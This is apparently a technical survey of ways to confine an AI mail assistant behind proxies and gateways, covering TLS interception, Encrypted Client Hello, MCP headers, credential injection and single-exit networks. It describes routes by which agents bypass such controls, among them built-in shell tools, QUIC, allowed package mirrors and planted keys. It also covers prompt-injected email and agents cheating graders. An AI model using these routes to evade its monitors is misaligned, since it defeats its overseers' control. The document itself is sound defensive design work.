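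In the example, the key's label would exclude the site's operator. After reading the key, the agent could make no page requests, so it could not leak the key through its choice of pages. Schneider's rule against sending after reading is a cruder version with only two labels. Both are stricter than necessary because they also block requests unrelated to the secret. For example, an agent that has read one private message could no longer look up a train time on a public site without someone's approval. Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed allowlist, which ignores what the agent has read, is either insecure or too restrictive. Their labelled system completed somewhat fewer tasks than a permissive sandbox.

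A proxy alone has only part of the information it needs for labelling. It can label the mail that Gmail returns through it, but it cannot detect which local files the agent has read. The safe assumption is that the agent has read every file it can open, which would lead to still more refusals.

### Reading a message as its receiver will

Everything so far assumes that the monitor knows what a request means. But it has to infer the meaning from the traffic, and the receiver may interpret the same traffic differently. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, call this a fundamental problem for systems that watch a network for attacks, because a skilled attacker can exploit any difference between the two interpretations.

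They identify three causes: the monitor may not implement the whole protocol, different receivers may interpret the same message differently, and the monitor may not know whether a message reaches the receiver. More careful programming can fix the first, but the other two remain unless the monitor has outside knowledge of the receiver and the network. Incomplete implementations were common in practice. *Network Intrusion Detection* cites a 1998 test by Ptacek and Newsham in which none of four commercial systems correctly handled one routine feature of the Internet's basic protocol.

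Handley and colleagues propose a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites messages so that they can be read in only one way. They found more than 70 such rewrites for the Internet's basic protocols, but also an ambiguity that rewriting cannot remove. The device needs memory to track unfinished exchanges, it slows traffic, and some rewrites break legitimate uses such as network diagnostics. An overloaded normaliser can refuse traffic instead of letting it through unchecked, but an attacker might then overload it deliberately to cut off honest users. If both ends of a connection cooperate to hide something, *Network Intrusion Detection* offers little hope that any device between them can prevent it, which agrees with Lampson's analysis.

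A proxy for one agent and one service is in a better position than a general intrusion detector. It can end the agent's connection, interpret the request and write a new one to Gmail, so Gmail never receives the agent's original packets. The proxy's developer also has to understand only one receiver. How Gmail treats the contents of a request is still uncertain, but the proxy can reduce this uncertainty by rebuilding each request from the fields it is programmed to handle and refusing any request with other fields. When Google adds a feature, the proxy will also refuse legitimate requests with new fields until somebody updates the rules.

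### From perfect to partial enforcement

In Schneider's theory, a monitor either enforces a rule or doesn't. A monitor that misses one forbidden request in a million therefore counts as a failure, just like one that misses them all, although users would value the two very differently.

Ray's model includes a case in which a monitor misses each forbidden request independently with the same probability β. The chance that at least one of H attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ, which is about 63% for β = 1% and 100 attempts. But real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers learn from refusals and repeat whatever worked.

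Refusals also change what the agent does next. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, and have equally accurate monitors, but need different amounts of blocking to prevent every violation. After a refusal, one agent may stop while the other tries another forbidden action. Records of an agent running without a monitor therefore can't show how well a monitor would work.

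Ray tested this with a small language model as the agent and other small models as judges of its tool calls. Without a judge, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. A strict judge reduced this to 4 but blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks still succeeded, a drop from 45 that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict judge and 5 succeeded only with it. The judges were fallible models, so these figures do not apply to a proxy with fixed rules about sending and deleting.

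The theory does not determine how often agents attempt forbidden actions, what share of those attempts such a proxy intercepts, or how much of the remaining damage a user can undo.

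## Designs for reading and controlling encrypted traffic

A proxy has to see inside the encrypted request to distinguish sending a message from drafting one. Some cruder rules need only the information that TLS leaves readable, and the administrator (whoever runs the proxy) may prefer to start with those.

### Filtering by server name

*Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes how each improvement in encryption has hidden something that firewalls used to read. Under TLS 1.2, a firewall could read the server's certificate. TLS 1.3 encrypted the certificate, so firewalls switched to reading the server name in the client's first message. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) now hides that name too.

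ECH puts one first message inside another. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, define it as follows:

1. The site publishes its hosting provider's public key in the name-lookup system.
2. The agent's machine writes an inner message with the real server name and encrypts it with that key.
3. It places the result in an outer message, which carries a harmless name that many of the provider's sites can share.
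4. The provider's server decrypts the inner message and continues with the site it names. If decryption fails, the server answers the outer message instead. The agent's machine then sends no data over that connection and can try again with a newer key.

A device on the path can see which provider the agent is contacting, but not which of the provider's sites. It can identify the site if the agent's machine looks up the site's name without encryption, or if the site has its own IP address, as *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) points out.

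The Internet Engineering Task Force, the main standards body for Internet protocols, published ECH as RFC 9849 in March 2026. Few sites outside the hosting company Cloudflare support it. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues found ECH on 8.2% of 13.4 million domains in February 2025, and Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. In mid-2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day. Firefox made only about 180 million genuine ECH connections a day, and sent a dummy ECH field in more than 60 billion others. A firewall therefore can't block ECH by looking for the field without also blocking ordinary traffic.

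Agents usually call services through a software library instead of a browser, so the library determines whether they use ECH. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries, did not support ECH until version 4.0 in April 2026 (OpenSSL, 2026). An agent's developer could therefore get ECH through a routine update. The service must also support ECH, and programs often call a subdomain such as "api". Hajda and colleagues found 5,207 cases in which a site's main domain supported ECH but a subdomain did not, and "api" was the third most common label among those subdomains.

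An administrator who controls the agent's machine can keep the name readable. Rescorla and colleagues mention that central settings can turn ECH off if the client software obeys them. Campling and colleagues add that the administrator's name server can remove the ECH key from its answers, so the client falls back to an ordinary first message. An agent that uses an explicit proxy reveals the name anyway, because it asks the proxy to connect to a named host.

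A readable name is still weak evidence because the agent's machine writes it, so the filter relies on information from the program it is meant to restrict. According to Campling and colleagues, proxies usually treat the name as provisional and check it against the name lookup, the reputation of the numeric address and the server's certificate. The proxy gets the certificate by opening its own connection to the server.

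### Inference from traffic patterns

The size and timing of encrypted packets can reveal what a conversation is about. Chatbots often send their answers a word or part of a word at a time, so packet sizes can reflect the lengths of those pieces. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used this to reconstruct 29% of an AI assistant's encrypted responses and to infer the topic of 55%. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing from 28 language models to detect conversations about a chosen sensitive topic. For many of the models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without raising any false alarms. Padding the packets, sending several pieces together and injecting extra packets each weakened the attack but did not stop it.

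Agents also leave patterns in encrypted traffic, because each tool call adds a pause and an exchange of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used encrypted traffic to identify which agent a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of actual cases found, and its maximum is 1.

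These results matter more for privacy than for control. An eavesdropper learns something by recognising a tenth of the conversations about a topic, but a proxy that recognises only a tenth of the requests to send mail is nearly useless. False alarms are also a problem when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 100,000 requests were attempts to send mail, and a classifier recognised 95% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of all other requests. A proxy that refused every flagged request would block 95 attempts to send mail and 999 harmless requests, so about 91% of its refusals would be mistakes. Such a classifier could prompt someone to review the assistant's activity, but it can't replace a rule based on the request's contents.

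### How TLS interception works

TLS normally stops a stranger from impersonating Gmail, because the agent's machine accepts only a certificate signed by an authority it trusts. Interception works by adding the proxy's own authority to the machine's list of trusted authorities.

1. The administrator creates a certificate authority, which is a key pair for signing certificates. The private key stays in the proxy, and the administrator installs the matching certificate on the agent's machine as trusted.
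2. The agent opens a connection to gmail.googleapis.com. Either the agent's settings or the network's routing directs this connection to the proxy.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to Gmail and verifies Gmail's real certificate.
4. The proxy creates a new certificate for gmail.googleapis.com, signs it with the local authority's key and presents it to the agent. The agent's machine accepts it.
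5. Two encrypted sessions now exist, with different keys. The proxy decrypts the agent's request and checks the method, path and body against its rules.
6. If the rules allow the request, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to Gmail. Otherwise it returns an error. Gmail's reply takes the same route in reverse.

In step 5, the mail assistant's proxy allows a request whose path ends in "drafts" and refuses one whose path ends in "drafts/send". This works without Gmail's cooperation because the proxy connects to Gmail as an ordinary TLS client. Some services require the client to prove its identity too, using a private key during the handshake. Interception then fails unless the proxy has that key.

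ECH does not prevent this form of control. A proxy that does not support ECH ignores the encrypted inner message and answers the outer one. According to Rescorla and colleagues, the agent's machine can then retry without ECH if it accepts the proxy's certificate for the outer name; otherwise the connection fails. A device without a certificate that the machine trusts cannot forge the signal to turn ECH off.

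### Where interception fails

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a working system for controlling a model's network access. During training, the model practises tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated, disposable computing environments. It needs the network to install software, but unrestricted access could harm outside systems or let it score well without doing the task. A separate component for each sandbox therefore receives every packet and passes on only what the policy allows. Permitted traffic goes through tunnels to a shared exit service, which records which sandbox made each request. The per-sandbox component can also redirect requests for software packages to internal copies.

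Most of this control relies on destinations, protocols and name lookups. To read encrypted requests as well, Reflection installed its certificate authority in the sandboxes. Some programs ignore the machine's list of trusted authorities and keep their own, so Reflection also had to add its authority to the lists of several programming environments and configure common package managers. Any other program with its own list needs further work. Programs with strict certificate pinning remain incompatible because they accept only a particular certificate or key for a service and reject the proxy's substitute even if the machine trusts it.

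*Beam Model Technical Report* was written by the system's builder and does not report how many programs failed or how often the policy missed something. Reflection also had favourable conditions, because it chose the software in its sandboxes. A user whose mail assistant is a closed commercial program may be unable to change which certificate authorities it trusts.

In both cases the failure is safe, because the program refuses to connect and no request gets past the proxy unchecked. Attempts to fix the failure can create risks. An administrator may exempt a pinned program from decryption, and the proxy then forwards its requests without reading them. A developer may turn off certificate checking in the agent, which removes the error but lets anyone on the network path impersonate the service. It is safer to replace the program or do without it.

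QUIC, a newer way to transport web traffic with TLS 1.3 built in, can carry requests past the proxy. It runs over UDP instead of TCP, the protocol web traffic traditionally uses, and many intercepting proxies handle only TCP. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names the Claude Desktop application as a program that may bypass interception through QUIC. The ShieldNet system therefore blocks UDP traffic to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Clients that find QUIC blocked generally fall back to TCP, so the rule slows traffic somewhat but seldom breaks a service. Because the rule leaves other ports open, an administrator can go further and let the agent's machine connect only to the proxy, which blocks QUIC and every other protocol the proxy cannot read.

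### Objections to decryption

The main security objection to interception is that it puts valuable secrets in one place. The proxy holds the user's mail and tokens as well as the local authority's private key, and anyone who steals that key can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the authority. The agent also relies on the proxy to check Gmail's real certificate, and some commercial interception products have done such checks badly.

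The privacy objection is that inspection exposes the messages of people who never agreed to it. Campling and colleagues present the administrators' side, arguing that schools may have a legal duty to filter content and that wholesale finance firms may have to keep complete records of their communications. They also object that software can turn on ECH without the device owner's knowledge. They argue that ECH may harm privacy, because proxies use the server name to choose which connections to leave encrypted and may decrypt more without it. They offer no measurements for this, and two of the five authors work for Broadcom, which sells network security products.

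These arguments mostly concern people who browse the web on someone else's network. The case for decryption is stronger when users run a proxy for their own agent, because they are already allowed to read everything in their mailbox. It is weaker when an employer decrypts the traffic of an assistant that also handles an employee's private mail, or when another company hosts the proxy. In every case, the people who wrote to the user have no say, but this is also true when the user gives the same mail to an AI company's model.

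The administrator can also greatly limit the exposure. Only the agent's sandbox needs to trust the local certificate authority, so a stolen key does not endanger the user's browser. An agent with an allowlist contacts few services. The proxy can decrypt traffic to Gmail, for example, and refuse connections to unknown hosts without decrypting anything. The proxy's log can record each request's method and path but omit its text.

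### Cryptographic alternatives

*BlindBox* (2015), by Sherry, Lan and colleagues, lets a middlebox enforce rules on encrypted traffic by searching it for keywords. The sender cuts its text into short pieces, encrypts each piece in a searchable form and sends these alongside the normal encrypted stream. A setup procedure gives the middlebox its keywords in the same encrypted form without revealing the encryption key. The middlebox can then detect matches but cannot read the rest. Setup took about 97 seconds per connection with 3,000 rules, so the design suits long-lived connections.

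A dishonest sender could supply pieces that do not match its real message, so in *BlindBox* the receiver recomputes the pieces from the decrypted text and compares them with those the sender supplied. The design assumes that at least one end is honest. An attacker may control the agent, so Gmail would have to be the honest end and would need to run BlindBox.

*Multi-Context TLS* (Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, 2015), or mcTLS, divides a connection into parts with separate keys. The two ends can let a middlebox read the headers but not the body, or read without altering anything. Each end contributes half of the key material for each part, so a middlebox gains access only if both agree. Separate integrity codes for the ends, the permitted writers and the permitted readers show who could have changed a record. The extra computation is moderate, but both ends have to adopt the new protocol.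 Google, for example, would have to change Gmail's servers and consent to the user's proxy.

*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) leaves the service unchanged. The client sends its normal TLS traffic and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the middlebox that a statement is true without revealing why. The statement has three parts:

1. The client knows the session key that belongs to the handshake the middlebox observed.
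2. The encrypted request decrypts to a particular text under that key.
3. That text satisfies the policy.

The first part is needed because, with common TLS ciphers, a dishonest client could create a message that decrypts to different texts under different keys. The middlebox drops any request without a valid proof, so it does not have to trust the client.

Grubbs and colleagues tested the idea mainly by filtering encrypted name lookups. Verifying a proof took the middlebox 2 to 5 milliseconds, but producing one took the client several seconds, and tens of seconds in some applications. Clients might also have to store hundreds of megabytes of data. *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024) moved much of the work into idle time between requests and reduced the added delay for name lookups to less than 300 milliseconds. It can also let requests through before their proofs arrive, which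 removes the delay. That option would be wrong for sending or deleting mail, because Gmail would have carried out the request before the middlebox discovered a violation.

| Design | What the middlebox learns | Works if the service stays unchanged? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS interception | The whole request | Yes | A signing key to protect; pinned programs fail |
| BlindBox | Whether certain keywords occur | No | About 97 seconds of setup for 3,000 rules |
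| mcTLS | The parts that both ends open to it | No | A new protocol at both ends |
| Zero-knowledge middlebox | That the request satisfies the policy | Yes | Seconds of computation, or under 300 milliseconds of delay in *Zombie*, for a name lookup |

Of the three alternatives, therefore, only zero-knowledge proofs suit a service that cannot be changed. But the work of proving generally grows with the amount of text the rule covers, and an email draft may be long and include attachments, while a name lookup is very short. A user who runs the proxy also gains little from hiding mail from it. The approach would be more useful with a hosted proxy, whose owner has no need to read the mail.

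### Addressing the gateway openly

An MCP gateway doesn't need to intercept traffic, because the agent connects directly to the gateway's address. The gateway presents a certificate in its own name and opens a second TLS connection to the service. As with interception, there are two TLS sessions with a policy check between them. But the gateway doesn't forge a certificate for a service such as Gmail, so the agent's machine doesn't have to trust a certificate authority that can impersonate other sites, and pinning and ECH are no longer obstacles.

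Until recently, the gateway still had to search the message body for the tool's name. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), requires the agent's software to copy two fields from the body into HTTP headers. Mcp-Method gives the type of request, such as tools/call, and Mcp-Name gives the tool's name. A gateway can read both before the body arrives, which reduces the parsing it has to do. TLS encrypts the headers along with the rest of the request, so a device without the keys still cannot read them.

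Because the tool name is copied into the header, a request could name the drafting tool there and a different tool in the body. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ, with HTTP status 400 and a HeaderMismatch error. A missing required header also counts as a mismatch. Older versions of MCP don't have this rule, so gateways that enforce a policy based on the headers should check the declared protocol version and refuse requests that declare an older version or none.

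MCP's maintainers are inconsistent about how far a gateway may rely on the headers. In its release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". But the proposal that introduced the headers, Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization*, warns that a language model or a malicious client may influence values taken from a tool's arguments, and that intermediaries must not treat these values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions.

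The cautious advice is better for a user who cannot change the service. If a gateway reads only the headers, its protection depends on the server's operator having correctly implemented the check that the headers match the body. A gateway can safely refuse a call as soon as the header names a forbidden tool. Before allowing a call, it should read the body, check the match itself and forward the request only if the two agree. To do this it must hold the message in memory, which the headers were partly meant to avoid.

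The specification tells clients to encode a tool name that contains characters unsuitable for a header, so one name can appear in two forms. A gateway with a list of forbidden names might miss the encoded form. A gateway with an allowlist would refuse it as unknown, even if the tool is legitimate, unless the gateway decodes the name first.

Many useful rules depend on a tool's arguments, which the two standard headers omit. A server can mark an argument to be copied into another header, but only if it is text, a whole number or a true-or-false value. A gateway that permits "drafts to colleagues only" would have to read the recipients from the body, because they are a list. The server's author, not the user, decides which arguments to mark. Model Context Protocol advises against marking sensitive ones because proxies and logging systems can read the headers.

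Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, argue that Envoy is unsuited to this work because it bases decisions on header fields and cannot interpret the meaning of tool calls. In Avlasov and Hughberg's GitHub example, however, Envoy extracts the tool's name from the body, so this is no longer true of every configuration. Steinder and Franke's other objection, that agent protocols change faster than Envoy's releases, applies to any gateway. Since the July revision, for instance, a server that needs the user's confirmation or a missing detail during a call returns its question as a result, and the agent now repeats the original call with the answer attached. A gateway has to apply its rules to the repeated call as well, because the agent could have changed the arguments.

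The headers are part of MCP's web-based transport. An MCP server can also run as a program on the agent's machine and exchange messages with the agent without using the network, so a gateway elsewhere never receives those calls. When the local server contacts Gmail, an intercepting proxy can still read the web request, so an administrator may need both the gateway and the proxy.

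## Designs that force an agent's traffic through a gateway

A gateway with good rules does not restrict an agent that can reach the service another way. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent runtimes to a gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools enabled. The model then carried out the sensitive action with those tools, without consulting the gateway.

Kodathala ranks three safeguards against tools that let an agent bypass the gateway. The weakest is a program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes and reports an error if such tools are enabled alongside the gateway. A network whose only exit is the gateway is stronger, and keeping the service's keys on the gateway is strongest. Neither of these two relies on the agent's own settings or requires changes to the service.

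### A network with one exit

The agent runs in a container or virtual machine on an internal network with no direct connection to the internet. The proxy is connected to both this network and the internet. If the agent's software ignores its proxy settings and tries to contact Gmail directly, the connection fails.

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, draws on experience with products that control employees' use of online services. Those products work better when the network blocks direct access than when they rely on each client to send them its traffic. Hartman suggests firewall rules, sidecars, and name servers that answer with the proxy's address instead of the service's. The name-server method is weak by itself, because a program that already has the service's IP address doesn't need to look it up.

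A network with one exit works only if the container or virtual machine confines the agent and the administrator has found every exit. Some exits are easy to miss. If the agent can start a program outside its container, or ask a permitted service to fetch a web page, that program or service makes connections that bypass the proxy. The administrator must also control where the agent runs, and the user of a hosted assistant does not. Hartman concedes that shared development machines without container isolation remain exposed.

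### Keeping the key in the proxy

With credential injection, the proxy holds the service's key and adds it to approved requests. Deno's *Claw Patrol* describes a gateway that the software company Deno built for its own operations agents. The agent sends a placeholder, and the gateway replaces it with the real token. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes the same substitution for agents in containers, where a thief would find only stand-in tokens that are useless without the proxy. The mail assistant would create a draft as follows:

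1. The assistant writes the request and puts a placeholder where Gmail expects the token.
2. The proxy reads the request, either by TLS interception or because the assistant addresses the proxy openly, and compares it with the rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the user's token and sends the request to Gmail.
4. Gmail creates the draft, and the proxy returns Gmail's reply to the assistant.

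Gmail already rejects requests without a valid token, so if the assistant bypassed the proxy, its request would fail because it would carry only a placeholder. This helps enforce the route without any change to Gmail. The proxy must insert the token only in requests to Gmail, and only in the field meant for it. Otherwise, it might send the token to another site or write it into text that the assistant can read.

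Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a system of this kind made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran 16 checks from code inside its sandbox, and all gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had no GitHub key. They found no key in the sandbox's environment variables or in 12 places where programs often store keys. No key reached any of three echo services, which send back whatever they receive. The test was small, and it did not cover redirects or attempts to capture a token during renewal. A connection to an economic data service failed because the system put the key in a header while the service expected it in the web address. The failure exposed nothing, but it shows that an administrator must configure the correct form of authentication for each service.

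Moving a key does not narrow what it permits. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats on a scale of up to 25. With the system in place, the score for a user pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a sidecar that holds the keys for a group of healthcare agents. An attacker who takes over an agent can't copy the keys but can still make requests through the sidecar, which checks their rate, size and destination. Those checks would not stop the mail assistant from sending mail, because drafting and sending have the same destination. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose giving the agent a narrowly defined action instead of a key, so that the program holding the key accepts only web requests that fit a fixed form. They have built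 a prototype and planned an evaluation.

Where the service supports it, Hartman prefers to have a broker use the long-lived key to obtain a short-lived token and give that token to the agent, which then contacts the service directly. This way, requests don't have to pass through a proxy, but the token's permissions can be only as narrow as the service allows. Gmail, for example, has no permission for drafting mail without sending it, so a one-minute token for drafting would still let the agent send mail for that minute.

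*Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) argues that most companies should use the proxy instead. Posta's company sells such a gateway, but the technical argument is sound. Tying a token to a private key stops a thief from using the token, but only if the service checks for the key on every request. Most services, including GitHub for its personal access tokens, don't make this check.

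An agent can make some harmful requests without the user's key. It could send mail it has read to any reachable site that requires no login. Or, if an attacker's email contained the key to an account on a permitted service, the agent might store the user's data in that account. An allowlist of destinations would not prevent this, because the service is on it. The proxy can prevent it by discarding any credential the agent supplies and adding only the user's own.

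### SplitBench's relay and proxy

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework for testing AI coding agents without letting them cheat. It combines a closed network with credential injection. The design is partly a response to a July 2026 incident in which agents got past network controls through a package mirror they were allowed to use. The agent works in a container with at most two exits.

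One exit is a relay to the company that runs the agent's model. The relay adds that company's key, so the agent never holds it. By default, it forwards only requests for the model's output and blocks the company's other functions, such as file storage and web search. An agent could use file storage to leave material for a later run on the same account. Web searches would run from the model company's servers and never pass through SplitBench's controls.

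The other exit is an egress proxy, which SplitBench adds only for tasks that need outside sites, such as a package repository. Each task has its own allowlist of domains. The proxy refuses a connection to an allowed domain if the name resolves to an internal address, or if the server name in the TLS handshake belongs to a different host. Without these checks, an agent could use an allowed name to reach another destination.

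Firewall rules on the host machine stop the relay and the proxy from contacting the host or any private address, even if an attacker takes over either one. But the rules don't cover public addresses, so a compromised proxy could presumably still connect the agent to any public site.

SplitBench seems to have little effect on the agents' performance. Two agents each attempted 180 tasks twice in the original benchmarks and twice in SplitBench. One passed 121 and 120 tasks in the original benchmarks, and 118 and 125 in SplitBench. The other passed 142 in both original runs, and 140 and 134 in SplitBench. The median working time hardly changed.

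The evidence about security is weaker. Houlamy and colleagues had an AI model try 360 times to cheat the grading, and no attempt succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench. However, they told the model not to attack the relay, the proxy or the host machine, because the model's safeguards otherwise made it stop. The attempts therefore tested the grading rather than the network controls. They reviewed the relay and proxy code separately.

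Houlamy and colleagues also acknowledge that allowing a domain lets the agent use everything the service offers there, since the proxy checks a connection's destination but not its contents. An agent that may download a library from a site could also read a published solution there, or leave data for a later run. They suggest checking individual requests as future work, though the mail assistant needs such checks from the start. The proxy would have to inspect encrypted traffic to perform them.

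### Services that accept only the gateway

A service can make a gateway mandatory by refusing connections from anywhere else. Some business services let a customer list the IP addresses from which its accounts may connect. If the list contains only the gateway's address, a stolen access key won't work unless the thief can connect through another program behind that address. Certificates are more precise than addresses. Under mutual TLS, both the client and the service must prove their identity, so the service can accept only a gateway that has the right private key.

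Mandato (Racioppi, 2026) is an MCP proxy that relies on mutual TLS. It checks each tool call against a mandate, a digitally signed document in which a person or company sets out what an agent may do. The mandate lists the permitted tools and, for each one, can restrict the arguments, set a quota and require someone's confirmation before a call goes ahead. Mandato refuses any call not covered by a valid mandate, and it decides this without using a language model. An agent can pass some of its authority to another agent, but it can't loosen the limits.

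A mandate for the mail assistant could permit ten new drafts a day and leave out every tool that sends or deletes. Racioppi keeps the conditions on arguments simple so that people can audit them. These conditions include lists of permitted values and text prefixes, but not suffixes, so a mandate could not permit every address that ends in a company's domain. Its author would have to list each colleague's address.

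Racioppi claims that an agent cannot bypass Mandato, because the MCP servers behind it accept only sessions that use the proxy's certificate, but also says in the same description that the servers need no modification. Both statements can be true if a company runs its own MCP servers and can require the certificate by changing a setting, but not for Gmail's MCP server, because only Google could add that requirement.

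A user could run a separate MCP server for Gmail that accepts only Mandato's certificate. An agent that held the Gmail token could still bypass Mandato and the MCP server and call Gmail directly. To prevent that, the user would have to keep the token only on the MCP server or block the agent's other routes to Gmail. Racioppi describes Mandato as under construction and gives a plan for testing it, but reports no results.

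### Headers that restrict accounts

Several large services already let a customer's proxy limit which organisations' accounts can be used through it. The proxy intercepts the traffic and adds a header listing the approved organisations, and the service blocks accounts that belong to any other. Companies wanted this to keep employees from signing in to private accounts at work and copying files into them. Slack offers such headers for its workspaces, and OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one for ChatGPT. The same method could stop an agent from using a key to an attacker's account.

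How well a tenant restriction header would work depends on which requests the service checks. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* says its header applies to requests made with API keys and OAuth tokens as well as to people using a browser. It tells administrators to overwrite the header on every request, not just add it when missing, because otherwise a program could supply its own list. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) describes a header that covers web, API and git requests and can list up to 20 enterprises, but only enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can use it.

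Microsoft's header is less useful against a planted key. According to Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2*, a header added by a proxy restricts only signing in, so it does not stop someone from using a token copied from another machine. Microsoft offers a separate control for that on company-owned Windows devices.

For Gmail, Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* tells administrators to intercept all traffic to google.com and add a header listing the permitted company domains. The mail assistant calls gmail.googleapis.com, so these instructions appear to restrict which account can sign in rather than the assistant's later requests. Google also warns that the header may not prevent anonymous access. The header doesn't help a person with a private Gmail address, because it can't single out one consumer account from the rest.

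All these headers restrict whose account a program can use, not what the program can do in that account. A header that forbids sending could work the same way, but the service's operator would have to create it.

### Rules set by the service's operator

The operator of a website or internal system can restrict agents without rewriting the application by putting a reverse proxy in front of it. The operator points the service's public name at the proxy and sets the server's firewall to accept connections only from the proxy. Without the firewall rule, a client that knew the server's own address could bypass the proxy.

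Deno similarly keeps a production database on a private network that the agents' machines can't reach. Deno's gateway opens a tunnel to the database and interprets database commands, so it can let an agent read a table but refuse a command to delete it. Deno describes the software as alpha and says its range of protocols reflects the company's own needs.

A public website may want different rules for agents and people, so its reverse proxy has to recognise agents. Programs normally identify themselves in a header, but they can put any name there. Web Bot Auth, a scheme developed in the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses digital signatures instead. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs parts of each request, including the destination and an expiry time, and the reverse proxy fetches the key to check the signature. An online shop could then let a particular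 company's agent view products but not place orders.

The signature shows who operates the agent, but not what the user has permitted. An agent that signs nothing may look like an ordinary visitor, so the shop also needs a rule for unsigned automated traffic. A service could go further and require a particular gateway's signature, which would have the same effect as the certificate that Mandato needs. Only Google could add such a requirement to Gmail.

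### The mail assistant behind a mandatory proxy

Without Google's help, the user can still combine a closed network with credential injection. Waveguide describes a similar arrangement for its own agent, which works with Gmail and other services. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with one exit. A proxy there checks the path of each request, determines whether the action needs approval, adds the key and records the request. For the mail assistant, the user could set up the following controls:

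1. The assistant runs in a container with two exits, a relay to the company that runs its model and a proxy to Gmail.
2. The relay adds the model company's key and forwards only requests for the model's output.
3. The proxy allows requests that search or read mail or create a draft, and refuses all others.
4. The proxy discards any credential the assistant supplies and adds the user's Gmail token to permitted requests.
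5. A firewall outside the container lets the proxy contact only the addresses that Google publishes for its services.

The table shows how far these controls cover for one another.

| What goes wrong | What still limits the damage | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's software ignores the proxy settings | The container has no direct route | The request fails |
| A configuration mistake opens a direct route | The assistant has no Gmail token | It can send mail it has already read to any site, but can't use the mailbox directly |
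| The proxy's rules allow a forbidden Gmail request | The token covers only reading and drafts, including sending | The assistant may send mail or delete drafts, but can't delete received mail |
| An attacker takes over the proxy | The firewall and the token's scopes | The attacker can read all the mail, send messages and delete drafts |

Even if every control works, the proxy can't determine whether the assistant should have written a draft. Suppose the user asks for a message giving a customer the company's bank details, but an attacker's email has led the assistant to use a different account number. The operation is permitted and the recipient is right, so the proxy could detect the error only by checking the account number against the correct one, which is not in the request. Racioppi accepts the same limit for Mandato, whose constraints "bound authority, not judgment".

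Some gateways leave such decisions to a person. Onyx's gateway can pause before an agent sends an email and attach the key only after someone approves. At Deno, a language model checks the tone and formatting of an agent's draft support replies, and an employee then approves or edits each one. For the mail assistant, approval before each draft would add little, because the user reads every draft before sending it. The proxy could help more by listing the messages the assistant opened before it wrote the draft, so the user can look for the source of a suspicious detail.

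### The costs of a mandatory gateway

Hartman lists several drawbacks of sending every request through a proxy. Each request takes longer, heavy traffic can overload the proxy, and the proxy has to parse every service's message format. It is also a single point of failure. If the mail assistant's proxy stops working, the user can write drafts by hand, but a company whose agents respond to faults in its production systems may lose their help during a fault.

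If the proxy breaks, the administrator can't send traffic around it, because that would remove the restriction and the agent has no key of its own. Hartman wants the system to refuse requests when an essential part fails, but expects organisations under pressure to create undocumented ways around the system. The proposal therefore includes an emergency procedure that two people must authorise. It expires after 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow.

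Credential injection also gathers keys in one place. Posta acknowledges that a company's gateway ends up with a database of every user's tokens for GitHub, Slack and other services, and calls it "a high-value target". Hartman rates a takeover of the component that handles keys as a critical threat. He cites as a warning a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many AI companies. The attackers added credential-stealing code to LiteLLM's published packages.

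Hartman's main defence is to separate the component that approves requests from the one that handles keys, so that an attacker who controls only one can't do both. Posta recommends encrypting the stored tokens and having a separate program authorise each decryption. Neither measure removes the risk completely, because the proxy needs the token in readable form to add it to a request.

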